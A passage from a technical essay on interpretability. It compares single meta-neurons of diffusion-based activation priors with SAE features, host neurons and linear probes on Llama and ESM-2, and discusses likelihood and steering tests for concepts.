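The unit is lopsided, though. At (3, 3) its value is 8.57, but at (−3, −3) it is only 0.43, because SiLU sends large negative numbers nearly to zero. A second unit with both directions reversed would compute SiLU(−a) · (−b) and be lopsided the other way. Since SiLU(a) − SiLU(−a) = a, the two units' outputs add up to exactly ab. A 1-D probe reads only one of these units, but a unit in a later block can read their sum.

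Gated units also help somewhat when a concept changes the spread of a coordinate but not its mean. In the earlier example, x had a standard deviation of 3 in baseball passages and 1 in others. If both of a unit's directions pick out x, the unit computes SiLU(x) · x, which is never negative and grows quickly when x is large and positive. Its AUC is about 0.70, compared with 0.5 for any linear score and 0.80 for |x|. It does worse than |x| because its output is close to zero when x is large and negative.

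The noise matters more for a nonlinear score than for a linear one. Suppose the same four points, at t = 0.5, share a noise vector that adds 1 to the first coordinate and nothing to the second. The first coordinate is now always positive, so it no longer affects the sign of the product, and the unit's AUC drops from 1 to 0.75. The same noise would not change a linear score's AUC.

Training determines which of these possible functions a gated unit computes, and the best denoiser for four equally common points does not need the product. Units in later blocks are even harder to predict, because their inputs have already passed through other gated units and their boundaries can have more complicated shapes.

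A practical drawback of a curved score is that it gives no single vector to add to activations. At the point (1, 1), SiLU(a) · b rises fastest in the direction (0.93, 0.73), which increases both coordinates. At (−1, −1), it rises fastest in the direction (−0.07, −0.27), which decreases both. Adding a vector that strengthens the concept in one passage could therefore weaken it in another.

### The meta-neuron beside the linear probe

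The table compares the two tests for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

| | Linear probe | Meta-neuron |
|---|---|---|
| What the labels determine | all 4,096 weights | which unit to use, and its sign |
| Unlabelled activations | none | one billion, to train the GLP |
| Candidates | every direction in activation space | 98,304 units |
| Boundary in activation space | flat | usually curved |
| Multiplications per activation, after training | 4,096 | about 3.4 billion |
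| Same score on every run | yes | only with the same noise |
| Vector to add to an activation | yes | no |

If the test uses only the last token, the extra computation for the GLP is small compared with the work of running Llama. Both tests first require Llama to process every token of a text through about half of its layers. For a text of 100 tokens, one pass through the GLP adds about 1% to that work, while scoring every token would roughly double it. Training the GLP takes more computation than running it, but one GLP can be used to test for any number of concepts at its layer.

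Choosing a unit takes more than a handful of labels, even if they are used for nothing else. With ten positive and ten negative examples, a score unrelated to the concept has a 2 in 184,756 chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other, so we should expect about one of 98,304 such units to do it. With 100 examples of each kind, the best of these unrelated units would reach an AUC of about 0.68 by chance, and with 1,000 of each, about 0.56. A few hundred labels are therefore enough to identify a good unit for an easy concept, but a hard concept, whose best unit may reach only 0.7, requires more.

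### Results on two Llama models

Luo and colleagues ran the test on the 113 tasks and repeated it with SAE features and with Llama's own units. They also fitted dense probes, which are logistic regressions on all the units of a representation. The table gives average test AUCs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Host model and representation | Best single unit | All units |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama, 1 billion parameters** | | |
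| SAE features | 0.70 (0.67–0.73) | 0.85 (0.82–0.87) |
| Layer output | 0.77 (0.74–0.80) | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) |
| MLP neurons | 0.79 (0.77–0.82) | 0.93 (0.91–0.94) |
| GLP meta-neurons | 0.84 (0.81–0.87) | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) |
| **Llama, 8 billion parameters** | | |
| SAE features | 0.76 (0.73–0.79) | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) |
| Layer output | 0.77 (0.74–0.79) | 0.94 (0.93–0.96) |
| MLP neurons | 0.82 (0.80–0.85) | 0.94 (0.93–0.96) |
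| GLP meta-neurons | 0.87 (0.84–0.89) | 0.94 (0.92–0.96) |

Among single units, the meta-neurons score highest in both models, 0.05 above the MLP neurons and 0.11 to 0.14 above the SAE features. The intervals for meta-neurons and MLP neurons overlap slightly, but this overlap probably understates how reliable the lead is. For an average over 113 tasks, an interval of ±0.03 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.16 between tasks, so most of the width seems to come from some tasks being much harder than others, which affects every method alike. An interval for the average per-task difference would settle this, but Luo and colleagues give intervals only for each method's average.

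The GLP has more units to choose from than Llama's MLP layer, about 7 times as many for the larger model and 24 times as many for the smaller. The reported AUC comes from separate test data, so picking a unit that scored well by luck doesn't inflate it, but a larger pool can still contain better units. Luo and colleagues see no relation between the number of units and the score, and note that the GLP beats the SAE both where it has more units (the smaller Llama) and where it has fewer (the larger one). This is good evidence that the number of units doesn't explain the GLP's advantage over the SAE, but weaker evidence about its advantage over the MLP neurons, because the GLP has more units than the MLP layer in both models.

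The second column gives the scores for a logistic regression on the layer's output. This is a linear probe, so it too reduces the activation to one number, read along one direction. It scores 0.92 and 0.94, compared with 0.84 and 0.87 for the best meta-neuron. For the larger Llama, the best meta-neuron ranks a random pair of examples wrongly 13% of the time, and the linear probe does so 6% of the time. The linear probe is the better choice for someone who has labelled examples and only wants to detect the concept, because it is more accurate and takes much less compute.

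The best meta-neuron closes roughly half the gap between the best single coordinate of the layer's output and the linear probe, even though its direction isn't learned from labels. It closes 0.10 of a 0.17 gap for the larger Llama and 0.07 of a 0.15 gap for the smaller one.

The dense probes also give evidence on whether the concepts need curved boundaries. If many of the 113 concepts had the form of the four-point example, a logistic regression on the GLP's gated units should beat one on the raw activation, because the gated units could supply the products that the raw activation lacks. The two probes perform about equally well in both models. The probe on the GLP has many more weights to fit and may overfit, which could hide a small gain. But nothing in these results suggests that the meta-neurons do better because the concepts need curved boundaries.

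Luo and colleagues take the dense results to mean that Llama's activations already held the concepts in distributed form, which left the GLP little room to improve. They argue that 1-D probing is the more informative test for these tasks because it separates the methods more clearly and shows which of them represent a concept in a single unit. That is a fair reason to favor 1-D probing if the goal is to find units that people can inspect, but it is no reason to prefer a single unit as a detector. In a summary for general readers, they describe the GLP as holding "cleaner versions" of Llama's signals. This fits the single-unit scores, but when all the GLP's units are used together, they do no better than Llama's activations.

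The best meta-neurons for the 1-billion-parameter Llama score 0.84, higher than the 0.82 of the 8-billion model's own best units. They suggest that a GLP could therefore be an alternative to a larger language model for getting interpretable representations. However, the intervals overlap heavily, and this GLP has 3.3 billion parameters, so the small Llama and its GLP together are more than half the size of the large Llama. The large Llama also still scores higher on dense probes, 0.94 to 0.92 on the layer's output.

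### More training and more noise

Luo and colleagues found that the probing scores of GLPs for the smaller Llama rose with training compute, so the advantage does not come only from having many gated units. The scores fit a power law in compute and a straight line in the diffusion loss, and none of the curves had levelled off by the end of training. Dense probes on the GLPs also improved.

Two details of this experiment make the rise harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues kept one candidate unit per block before choosing on the validation set, so a GLP with 24 blocks had 24 candidates and one with 3 blocks had 3. Some of the advantage of deeper GLPs could come from those extra candidates. They also write that they "anchor at the last checkpoint", which appears to mean that they picked the units in the finished GLP and then measured the same units at earlier stages. If so, an earlier version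 of the GLP may have had a different unit that did better, and the true improvement would then be smaller than the curves show.

The absence of a plateau also doesn't mean the scores will rise quickly. If they stay linear in the loss, they will have the same diminishing returns from compute. On the fitted loss curve for the smaller Llama, the last 60-fold increase in compute lowered the loss from about 1.00 to 0.76. Another 60-fold increase would lower it only to about 0.64, so it should raise the probing score by about half as much as the last one did.

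The scaling trend was clearer at t = 0.5 than at t = 0.1. Luo and colleagues suggest that noisier inputs make the GLP's task harder, because it has to identify and keep the underlying concept, and that this separates good GLPs from poor ones. The extreme cases support this explanation. Near t = 0, the input still contains the concept almost intact, so even a poor GLP has units that can pass along whatever concentration Llama's activation had. At t = 0.5, a unit can do well only if the GLP recovers something the noise has obscured.

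No single noise level is best, because a high level favours units that draw on what the GLP has learned about the distribution, while a low level preserves concepts carried by narrow directions. The level can also be selected from the data. In their test on protein activations, Hinjos and Urcelay pooled the units at t = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so selecting a unit also selected a noise level.

### What the chosen units respond to

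For most tasks on the larger Llama, the best meta-neuron was near the middle of the GLP. Luo and colleagues compare this with diffusion models of images, whose middle layers are also the most useful for recognising content. A plausible reason is that the first blocks are close to the noisy input and the last ones are close to the predicted velocity, which is largely noise.

The baseball unit, neuron 769, is an exception. It is in the first block, so no gated units come before it, and its value depends on only two projections of the noisy activation. It therefore reaches an AUC of 0.99 without a deep computation inside the GLP. By layer 15, Llama had evidently computed most of what is needed to detect baseball, and the GLP adds only one gated product.

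To see what such units respond to outside the labelled tasks, Luo and colleagues ran about 16,000 web documents, each cut to at most 64 tokens, through both models and looked at the three that activated a unit most strongly. For the baseball unit, all three were news reports about baseball. This is stronger evidence than the AUC in one respect, because the labelled examples were only athletes' names. A unit that only recognized baseball players' names would be less likely to respond to a passage about a winning run.

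The contradiction unit, in the fifth of the six blocks, has an AUC of 0.74 on the task of detecting whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first. Luo and colleagues describe its top passages as expressions of disagreement. In one, the writer gives Henry Kissinger's view of the lesson of the Vietnam War and then rejects it. Another describes the Indian city of Surat as a diamond-polishing hub "but" with other attractions, and the third is by someone who loves yellow except as pollen on the driveway. Only the first involves a real disagreement, though all three contain a turn in the argument marked by the word "but". A unit that responded to such turns could do moderately well on the task without comparing the two sentences.

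The project page of Luo and colleagues also shows the unit chosen for entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The unit's top passages explain what the "bean protocol" is, define soil stabilisation, and describe a fan site about the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Each passage names something and then describes it, without drawing a conclusion from a premise. This resembles entailment only in that the second part restates or expands on the first.

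Three passages out of 16,000 are a very small sample from the extreme end of a unit's range. They can't confirm that a label is good, though they can expose a poor one, as they do for contradiction and entailment. A high score on the labelled task can't confirm a label either, as Gurnee and colleagues showed with their paper-title neuron. To establish that the baseball unit is selective, we would need to sample passages from its whole range, including those where its value is only moderately high.

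## Whether the prior adds information or gathers it

There are two possible explanations for why a meta-neuron tracks a concept better than any single SAE feature or host neuron. The first is discovery, meaning that the GLP captures structure that linear methods miss, much as a gated unit solves the four-point example by multiplying two coordinates. The second is gathering, meaning that the GLP combines in one unit information that other representations spread over several, as rotating the axes did in the 16-coordinate example.

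If the GLP adds information, a linear probe on another representation should do worse than the meta-neuron even when it can combine many units. If the GLP only gathers existing information, its lead should shrink as the other probe gets more units and soon disappear. The dense probes of Luo and colleagues favour the second explanation, because with all units in use the GLP did no better than Llama's own activations. But those results are averages over 113 tasks, and they don't show how many units of another representation it takes to match one meta-neuron.

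### What processing can add

Strictly speaking, a GLP can't add information about a concept. After training it is a fixed function, and its input is an activation mixed with noise unrelated to the concept. By the data processing inequality, no function of an activation has more mutual information with the concept than the activation itself has. AUC is limited in a similar way, since no score computed from activations can have a higher AUC than the true log-odds of the concept given the activation. The GLP's training data determine which function it computes, but they contain no information about the passage being tested.

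The same theorem applies to language models. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) gives the example of BERT, whose vectors contain no more information about any task than the original sentence does, yet are much more useful in practice. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, account for this by measuring information relative to a reader with limited abilities. Let V be the set of predictors the reader can use. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log loss that any of them can reach when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest loss without X. The usable information is

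I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information and processing can't increase it, but processing can increase it when V is smaller. For a reader with unlimited computing power, an encrypted message is as informative as its plain text, but for anyone else it is almost useless until they decrypt it.

The toy network that stores n + c and n shows this effect. Its two coordinates together determine c, so they contain one bit about baseball. The first coordinate alone contains 0.1 bits, because it determines c only when it is 0 or 10, which happens a tenth of the time. If we replace the first coordinate with the difference between the two, the total is still one bit, but the new coordinate contains all of it.

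A 1-D probe uses only one coordinate. If the GLP helps only probes limited to one or a few units, it has gathered information. If it also helps probes that can combine all the units of another representation, it has made information available that those probes couldn't use before.

### The protein study

In November 2026, Hinjos and Urcelay tested this on two versions of ESM-2, with 8 million and 650 million parameters. The inputs are proteins, which are chains of amino acids, and each amino acid (a residue) serves as a token. They read activations after layer 4 in the small model, where each has 320 coordinates, and after layer 18 in the large one, where each has 1,280. Both GLPs have 24 blocks. The small model's GLP trained on 500 million activations, and the large model's trained on 100 million.

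The 110 concepts came from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. Each is a label on residues, such as those inside a protein kinase domain, in a helix or at an active site. Hinjos and Urcelay fixed the list before running any probes and left out amino acid identity, which is trivial to decode. For each concept, they compared the best meta-neuron with the best unit of each of three other kinds: the 10,240 features of an SAE released by the InterPLM project, ESM-2's own MLP neurons, and the coordinates of its residual stream. They chose units on half of the evaluation proteins and scored them on the other half.

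They took the negative examples from the same proteins as the positive ones, so identifying the protein would not improve a unit's score. They also removed every evaluation protein from the GLP's training sample, because about 98% of these proteins were in the database the sample came from. Otherwise the GLP would have trained on activations it later classified.

Taking negatives from the same proteins makes some concepts hard to detect. Swiss-Prot numbers the copies of a repeated domain, and each number counts as a separate concept, so the third zinc finger in a protein is a negative example for the fourth. In the small model, the best meta-neuron had an AUC of 0.98 for unnumbered C2H2 zinc fingers, but only 0.80 for the fourth in a series. Other shortcuts remain possible. For example, transit peptides sit at the start of a protein, so a unit that tracked position in the chain could identify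 them fairly well.

The table gives the average test results for the best single unit of each kind. The measure is AUC for concepts and, for ten continuous properties, Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly.

| Representation | Concepts, 8M | Concepts, 650M | Properties, 8M | Properties, 650M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLP meta-neurons | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.555 |
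| SAE features | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.602 | 0.569 |
| ESM-2 MLP neurons | 0.877 | 0.850 | 0.563 | 0.373 |
| Residual stream | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.478 | 0.373 |

On the 110 concepts, the meta-neurons score highest in both models, beating the SAE by an average of 0.058 in the small model and 0.060 in the large one. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 0.048, which doesn't match its table.) Hinjos and Urcelay also compared the units concept by concept, which Luo and colleagues did not do for Llama. The best meta-neuron beat the best SAE feature on 104 concepts in the small model and 105 in the large one. It beat ESM-2's own neurons on 92 concepts in the small model and 109 in the large one.

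So the lead doesn't come from a few favourable concepts. The p-values are below 10⁻¹⁷ in the large model, but they overstate the evidence because the test assumes the concepts are independent. Many overlap. For example, chloroplast transit peptides, mitochondrial transit peptides and all transit peptides are separate entries. The GLP also had the most candidate units, with 92,160 for the small model across three noise levels, nine times as many as the SAE.

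The continuous properties, such as hydrophobicity, molecular weight and net charge, describe whole proteins, so Hinjos and Urcelay averaged each unit over all the residues of a protein before comparing it with the property. In the small model, meta-neurons did better than SAE features on eight of the ten properties. In the large model, SAE features did better on five properties and meta-neurons on four, with one tie. SAE features also had the largest lead, 0.799 against 0.610.

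The GLP for the large model was trained on a fifth as many activations, which might explain its weaker result. But its lead on the 110 concepts did not shrink, so the type of property probably matters too. Whatever the cause, a GLP does not concentrate every property better than an SAE does.

### Matching one unit with several

Hinjos and Urcelay then ran two tests on the concepts where the meta-neuron had outperformed the SAE, to see whether the SAE's features contained the same information in a more scattered form.

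In one test, they used linear regression to predict the winning meta-neuron's value from all 10,240 SAE features. The median R², the share of the meta-neuron's variance that the regression predicts on held-out data, was 0.76 in the small model and 0.73 in the large one. A weighted sum of SAE features therefore predicts most of the variance in a typical winning meta-neuron.

For the other test, they fitted joint probes to the 2, 5, 10 and 20 SAE features with the largest gaps between class means. They recorded the smallest number of features whose probe reached the meta-neuron's test AUC.

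| SAE features needed | Concepts, 8M | Concepts, 650M |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 | 23 | 43 |
| 10 | 36 | 32 |
| 20 | 28 | 12 |
| No match with up to 20 | 10 | 4 |

Combining up to 20 SAE features closed the gap with the meta-neurons for 94 of 104 concepts in the small model and 101 of 105 in the large one. Five features were enough for more than half the concepts in the large model. Hinjos and Urcelay conclude that the meta-neurons' advantage comes mostly from concentrating information, not from adding it. The counts support this conclusion, because a few SAE features would not have closed the gap so often if the GLP had captured information the SAE lacked.

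In the 16-coordinate example, every coordinate carried a faint version of the whole concept. A concept can also be split across SAE features so that each feature detects only some of the cases. Suppose that five features each respond to a different fifth of the residues in a domain and to nothing else. Each has an AUC of only 0.6, because it is zero both on the rest of the domain and on every residue outside it, but their sum has an AUC of 1. A meta-neuron that responds to the whole domain would have a much higher AUC than any one of these features without containing any information that the five together lack.

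Part of the GLP's lead may reflect a weakness of the SAE. In the large model, the best meta-neuron for protein kinase domains scored 0.993 and the best SAE feature scored 0.786. It took ten SAE features to match the meta-neuron. But a single coordinate of the residual stream scored 0.984, so this concept was nearly as concentrated in the host's activations as in the GLP, and the SAE had spread it across several features.

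### What the two tests leave open

The concepts that no joint probe matched are weak evidence for discovery. The median shortfall in AUC was only 0.0035 in the small model and 0.0041 in the large one. One of these concepts is the disulfide bond in the small model, where the regression predicted 96% of the meta-neuron's variance. That meta-neuron had an AUC of 0.997, so a joint probe could be very accurate and still fail to match it.

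The joint probe's largest shortfall against the meta-neuron was 0.171, in the small model, for residues that act as proton acceptors at an active site. The meta-neuron scored 0.803, so the joint probe scored about 0.63, which is below the 0.715 of the best single feature from the same SAE dictionary. This is probably because Hinjos and Urcelay chose the probe's features by the gap between class means, which depends on a feature's scale. A single coordinate of the residual stream scored 0.817, more than the meta-neuron, so this concept could already be detected without the GLP. In the large model, the largest shortfall was 0.054, on a different concept.

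An R² of about 0.75 is harder to interpret, because the unexplained quarter of the variance could matter a great deal or not at all. Suppose 1% of residues have a concept, and it raises a unit's value by three within-class standard deviations. The unit then has an AUC of 0.98 for the concept, but the difference between the classes accounts for only 8% of its variance. A regression could miss that difference entirely and still reach an R² of 0.75.

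The missing part could also be just noise. The GLP's input is a noisy activation, while the SAE's is clean. If the noise differs from residue to residue, no function of the clean activation can predict its effect. For a unit that projects the noisy activation onto a direction along which clean activations have a standard deviation of 1, R² could be at most 0.99 at t = 0.1 and 0.5 at t = 0.5. Noise might explain the result for the SH2 domain, where R² was only 0.17 in the small model even though ten SAE features matched the meta-neuron's AUC.

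It's also possible that the SAE discards the missing information. An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, and *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear transformation of the original activation can predict a large fraction of the error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the error can be large and still contain structure predictable from the activation. A meta-neuron could therefore be an ordinary projection of the activation and still be hard to predict from SAE features. It would contain information that the SAE features lack, but a linear probe on the activation could recover all of it.

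Hinjos and Urcelay's tests also can't establish that a straight line through activation space would do as well as the GLP, because they compare the GLP with this SAE. Each SAE feature has already passed through a nonlinear function, so a weighted sum of SAE features is a small neural network and can have a curved boundary. In the four-point example, which no linear probe can classify correctly, two SAE features, one for each positive point, would together match a gated unit exactly. Hinjos and Urcelay would count this as a match with two features, and so as gathering. A linear probe on all 320 or 1,280 coordinates would directly test whether a straight line is enough. Luo and colleagues fitted such probes on Llama, and the probes outscored the best meta-neurons on average.

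Two scores with the same AUC may also make different mistakes. If each separates the classes by two standard deviations and their errors are independent, both have an AUC of 0.92, but their sum has an AUC of 0.98. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a way to check for this. One trains a probe on a baseline B together with the new representation φ(X), then another on B with zeros in place of φ(X), and takes the difference in performance:

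Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]).

If B is the SAE's features and φ(X) is the winning meta-neuron, a difference near zero would be much stronger evidence than equal AUCs that the prior gathers information rather than adding it.

### The objection from rich encoders

A sceptic can accept all these scores and still doubt that they reveal anything about the host model, because a powerful enough encoder can turn almost any property of its input into a unit. For instance, one could define the encoder's first unit as the best possible classifier for the concept. That unit would score as high as the activation allows, however obscurely the host stored the information. The GLPs in the protein study are powerful. The small model's GLP has 80 million parameters, ten times as many as its host, and the large model's GLP has about twice as many as its host.

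*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a method for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers learn a map from the network's internal state to the algorithm's variables, exchange the value of one variable between two inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also fitted nonlinear maps to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The maps passed the test 100% of the time on a task that requires working out which person in a sentence receives something.

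The main reply is that those maps were free to fit the task, whereas a GLP trains without concept labels. The labels only choose a unit and its sign, which limits what they can achieve. There are about 10³⁰¹ ways to label a thousand residues "yes" or "no". Each unit puts the residues in one order, so a cutoff on it can reproduce at most 2,000 of those labellings exactly. All 92,160 units together can reproduce fewer than 200 million. A GLP therefore can't have a matching unit for every possible property. If its units match most of 110 concepts chosen in advance, their fit with the biologists' categories needs an explanation.

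This reply rules out fitting to the labels, but it doesn't show that training taught the GLP the concepts. A large collection of units may contain some good ones even without training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with dictionary or encoder directions fixed at, or kept close to, random values. These SAEs scored 0.69 on a test of how well individual features matched concepts, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. The 1-D scores of Luo and colleagues' GLPs rose with longer training, which is evidence that training matters there, but comparing a trained GLP with an untrained one of the same shape would measure training's contribution more directly.

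The reply also leaves open whether the host had computed the concept or only stored its ingredients. Computing anything that helps predict the clean activation lowers a denoiser's loss, so a large GLP could learn to combine information that the host keeps separate, even without labels. The joint probes answer this objection better. For most of the concepts, a weighted sum of at most 20 SAE features did as well as the meta-neuron, and computing those features takes only one matrix and one simple nonlinear step, so a long chain of computation inside the GLP was not necessary. If no small set of simpler units had matched the meta-neurons, the case for discovery would have been stronger, but there would also have been more reason to suspect that the GLP had computed the concepts itself.

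### What a gathered concept is good for

Concentration is most useful to someone who has no labels yet and wants to find out what a network represents. That person has to examine units one at a time, usually by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly.

In the example with five SAE features, this person would see five narrow patterns, each covering a fifth of the domain. Nothing in any one pattern shows that it belongs with the other four. To work out which features to combine, and with what weights, you need labels, so you must already have the concept in mind. One unit that covers the whole domain could reveal a concept that nobody had thought to label. Hinjos and Urcelay suggest using automated tools to describe individual meta-neurons, which would test this. They also suggest holding a meta-neuron at a chosen value while the GLP generates an activation, which would be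 simpler with one unit than with twenty.

For such uses a unit must also be selective, and the AUCs from this study are limited evidence of selectivity because all the negative examples came from proteins that contain the concept. A unit could separate kinase domains from the rest of the same proteins and still respond strongly to unrelated domains in proteins that have no kinase domain. Someone browsing its strongest activations would then see a mixture, and might not recognise the concept the unit scored highly on.

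## Likelihood tests and intervention tests

A GLP's predicted velocity, which a meta-neuron test does not use, contains an estimate of the clean activation. Researchers can use such estimates to work out how probable an activation is, or to make an edited activation more typical. Both uses suggest further tests for a concept, and researchers have tried several of these tests on activations.

### The likelihood ratio

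The most direct test needs two generative models, one of activations with the concept and one of activations without it. The score for an activation h is

log p(h | 1) − log p(h | 0).

By Bayes' rule, this differs from the log-odds only by the constant log(π₁/π₀), so with perfect models no other score has a higher AUC. If both models are Gaussians with the same covariance, the score is the linear probe derived earlier. If the covariances Σ₁ and Σ₀ differ, the squared terms no longer cancel. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, give the result as

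hᵀWh + wᵀh + constant,

where W = ½(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹) and w = Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ − Σ₀⁻¹μ₀. In the earlier example where x has a variance of 9 in baseball passages and 1 in others, W is ½(1 − 1/9) = 4/9, which is the coefficient of x² found there.

Like Σ, W has too many entries to estimate freely from a few thousand labels, so Zhu and Khalili build it from a few learned directions. In their test on harmful and harmless prompts, they fit the quadratic score directly to the labels instead of deriving it from two Gaussians. The linear probe was 92.9% accurate. The quadratic probe was between 88.9% and 94.7% accurate, depending on how many directions it used, so the extra flexibility could help or hurt.

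Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, used something closer to a true likelihood ratio to predict whether a language model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. In one version of their method, they fitted two Gaussians to the change in each coordinate from one layer to the next, one for questions the model got right and one for questions it got wrong. The log ratio of the two densities gave one score per coordinate and layer, and a sparse logistic regression combined the 100 most informative scores.

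The ratio predicted correctness better than either density alone on all four models tested. But the same regression on the raw coordinates, which doesn't require modelling the two distributions, did almost as well. Its AUC was between 0.0005 and 0.0039 lower, little more than the variation between cross-validation folds.

### Comparing denoising errors

A diffusion model has no formula for p(h), but one can still compute the likelihood of an activation h by running the flow from h back to noise and tracking how much the flow stretches or compresses space. This is slow in thousands of dimensions.

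A diffusion classifier takes a shortcut. It needs a conditional model, which receives a label along with the noisy example. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), a survey, describes the procedure for images:

1. Add noise to the example.
2. For each candidate label, run the model with that label and measure the squared error of its prediction.
3. Repeat with other noise draws and noise levels, and average the errors for each label.
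4. Choose the label with the lowest average.

The correct label should lower the error because it narrows down which clean examples could have produced the noisy one. The drawback is that every label requires many runs of the model.

For a concept that is present or absent, the score is the average error under "absent" minus the average error under "present". If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and the model is a perfect flow-matching denoiser, this score is a linear function of the activation. In that case, the classifier computes a projection but uses more compute than calculating it directly.

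A plain average over all noise levels from 0 to 1 doesn't give quite the best projection. Let sⱼ be the standard deviation within each class along principal axis j. The likelihood ratio weights that axis by the difference in means divided by sⱼ², while the average weights it by the difference divided by sⱼ. This puts the average halfway between the likelihood ratio and the plain difference of means.

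Suppose a concept shifts activations by 1 along an axis with standard deviation 1, and by 0.3 along another with standard deviation 0.1. The AUC is 0.78 for the difference of means, 0.90 for the plain average of errors and 0.99 for the likelihood ratio. Multiplying each squared velocity error by (1 − t)/t before averaging raises the average's AUC to that of the likelihood ratio. With perfect denoisers, this weighting gives exactly the log-likelihood ratio, even for classes that aren't Gaussian.

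We can't run this test with the GLPs of Luo and colleagues alone, because they take no label. A GLP makes one prediction for each noisy activation, which gives one error, and the test compares two. But if we trained a second model on baseball passages only, we could use the GLP for p(h) and score activations by p(h | baseball)/p(h). This ratio ranks activations in the same order as p(h | baseball)/p(h | not baseball), provided p(h) covers both. For a GLP trained on web pages, however, "not baseball" means everything else on the web, which is much easier to tell apart from baseball than other sports are.

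### Activation models that take a condition

*UniSteer* applies a related idea to language models' activations. Its flow-matching model was trained on about 270,000 examples, each paired with a text description, so one can write a new label without training a new classifier. To classify an activation, the method moves it partway towards noise under one label, moves it back under the same label, and measures how far it ends up from where it started. It repeats this for the other label and picks the label with the smaller distance.

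On ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements, the conditional model had AUCs of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 on three host models. On the same models, a difference of means scored 0.65, 0.73 and 0.77, and LoReFT, a method that learns small edits to activations, scored 0.89, 0.87 and 0.86. The comparison doesn't include a logistic regression on the activations, so it is unclear whether the conditional model beats an ordinary linear probe.

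The meaning of the score is also unclear. The flow is reversible, so a perfect solver would return every activation to its starting point with zero error under every label. *UniSteer* uses the Euler method, which approximates a curved path by straight steps, so the score reflects how badly those steps fit the path under each label. The score evidently correlates with toxicity, but it isn't a likelihood, and a more accurate solver could make the classifier worse.

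A condition can also be another activation. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) used Qwen3.5-9B's activations while reading a prompt to predict its activations while writing the answer. The same prompt can lead to different answers, so they sampled four answers to each of 500,000 prompts and averaged the activations over each answer. They trained a Gaussian model and a flow-matching model to predict the distribution of these averages. On a standard measure of how well a predicted distribution fits, the two models were within 3% of each other on all three collections of prompts, so the flow-matching model's greater flexibility helped little.

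One could use these models to compute a likelihood ratio, comparing how probable an answer's activation is after a prompt that asks for deception with how probable it is after an otherwise identical prompt that doesn't. He and Jiralerspong use a simpler method. They train logistic regression probes on real answers and apply them to the predicted activations. For all four groups of behaviours they tested, probing the predicted average worked better than probing the prompt's activations directly, though some of the gains were small.

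A likelihood ratio would also require more accurate distributions. Both models overestimated the variation among answers to the same prompt by 30% to 96%. An error in the average spread has little effect on a prediction of the mean, but it directly changes the squared terms in a likelihood ratio.

### Unusual activations

The denoising loss of an unconditional GLP provides a score for an activation without any labels. Luo and colleagues propose as future work that a high loss might flag unusual activations, as high denoising losses do for unusual images.

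A likelihood test measures how typical an activation is, not whether a particular concept is present. Suppose activations from baseball passages and from passages about other sports form two equally common Gaussian clouds of the same shape. The density p(h) is then symmetric about the midpoint between the clouds, so both kinds of passage have the same distribution of losses and the AUC is 0.5, however far apart the clouds are. A rare concept might raise the loss, but so might a rare language or a garbled web page, and these can't be told apart from the loss alone.

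Likelihood has often failed even as a measure of how unusual an image is. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) describes a failure that many researchers have reproduced. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assign higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers and handwritten digits than to photographs like those they were trained on.

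One explanation is that the densest region of a distribution can contain almost none of its samples. A standard Gaussian is densest at its centre, but in 4,096 dimensions nearly every sample lies about 64 units from it. Denoising loss has the same weakness. If standardised activations were Gaussian, a perfect GLP would give the all-zero vector half the average loss, although the host model would almost never produce that vector. Bomatter and colleagues also report two rival explanations. The models may estimate the density badly, or fine detail shared by all pictures may outweigh their content.

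A simple remedy is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. Bomatter and colleagues propose another that uses a flow-matching model, so it would suit a GLP. They run the flow backwards from the example to noise. For a typical example, the resulting coordinates should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the researchers test whether the coordinates are normally distributed and whether they are correlated. The correlation test looks for patterns along the order of the coordinates, so it may have little power on activations, whose coordinates have no meaningful order, unlike pixels.

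Likelihood tests don't fail on every kind of data. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested the likelihoods of flow models on 47 tabular datasets. The likelihoods had the best average AUC of 14 methods. Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast with images to the tables' fewer dimensions and weaker correlations.

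Their results on ten sets of embeddings, which are vectors that other neural networks produce from images or text, are more relevant to activations. Likelihood did better than six other neural detectors on nine of the ten sets. Its AUC ranged from 0.95 on embeddings of CIFAR-10 pictures to 0.50, no better than guessing, on embeddings of film reviews. Likelihood may therefore work better on activations than on raw pixels, but it can still miss some differences.

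### Pushing an activation and projecting it back

Testing whether the host model uses a concept requires an intervention, because none of these scores shows this. The usual intervention adds a vector for the concept, such as a difference of means, to the host's activations. A small vector may have no visible effect, and a large one can produce an activation unlike any the host normally has. The output may then change because the host is malfunctioning, regardless of what the vector represents.

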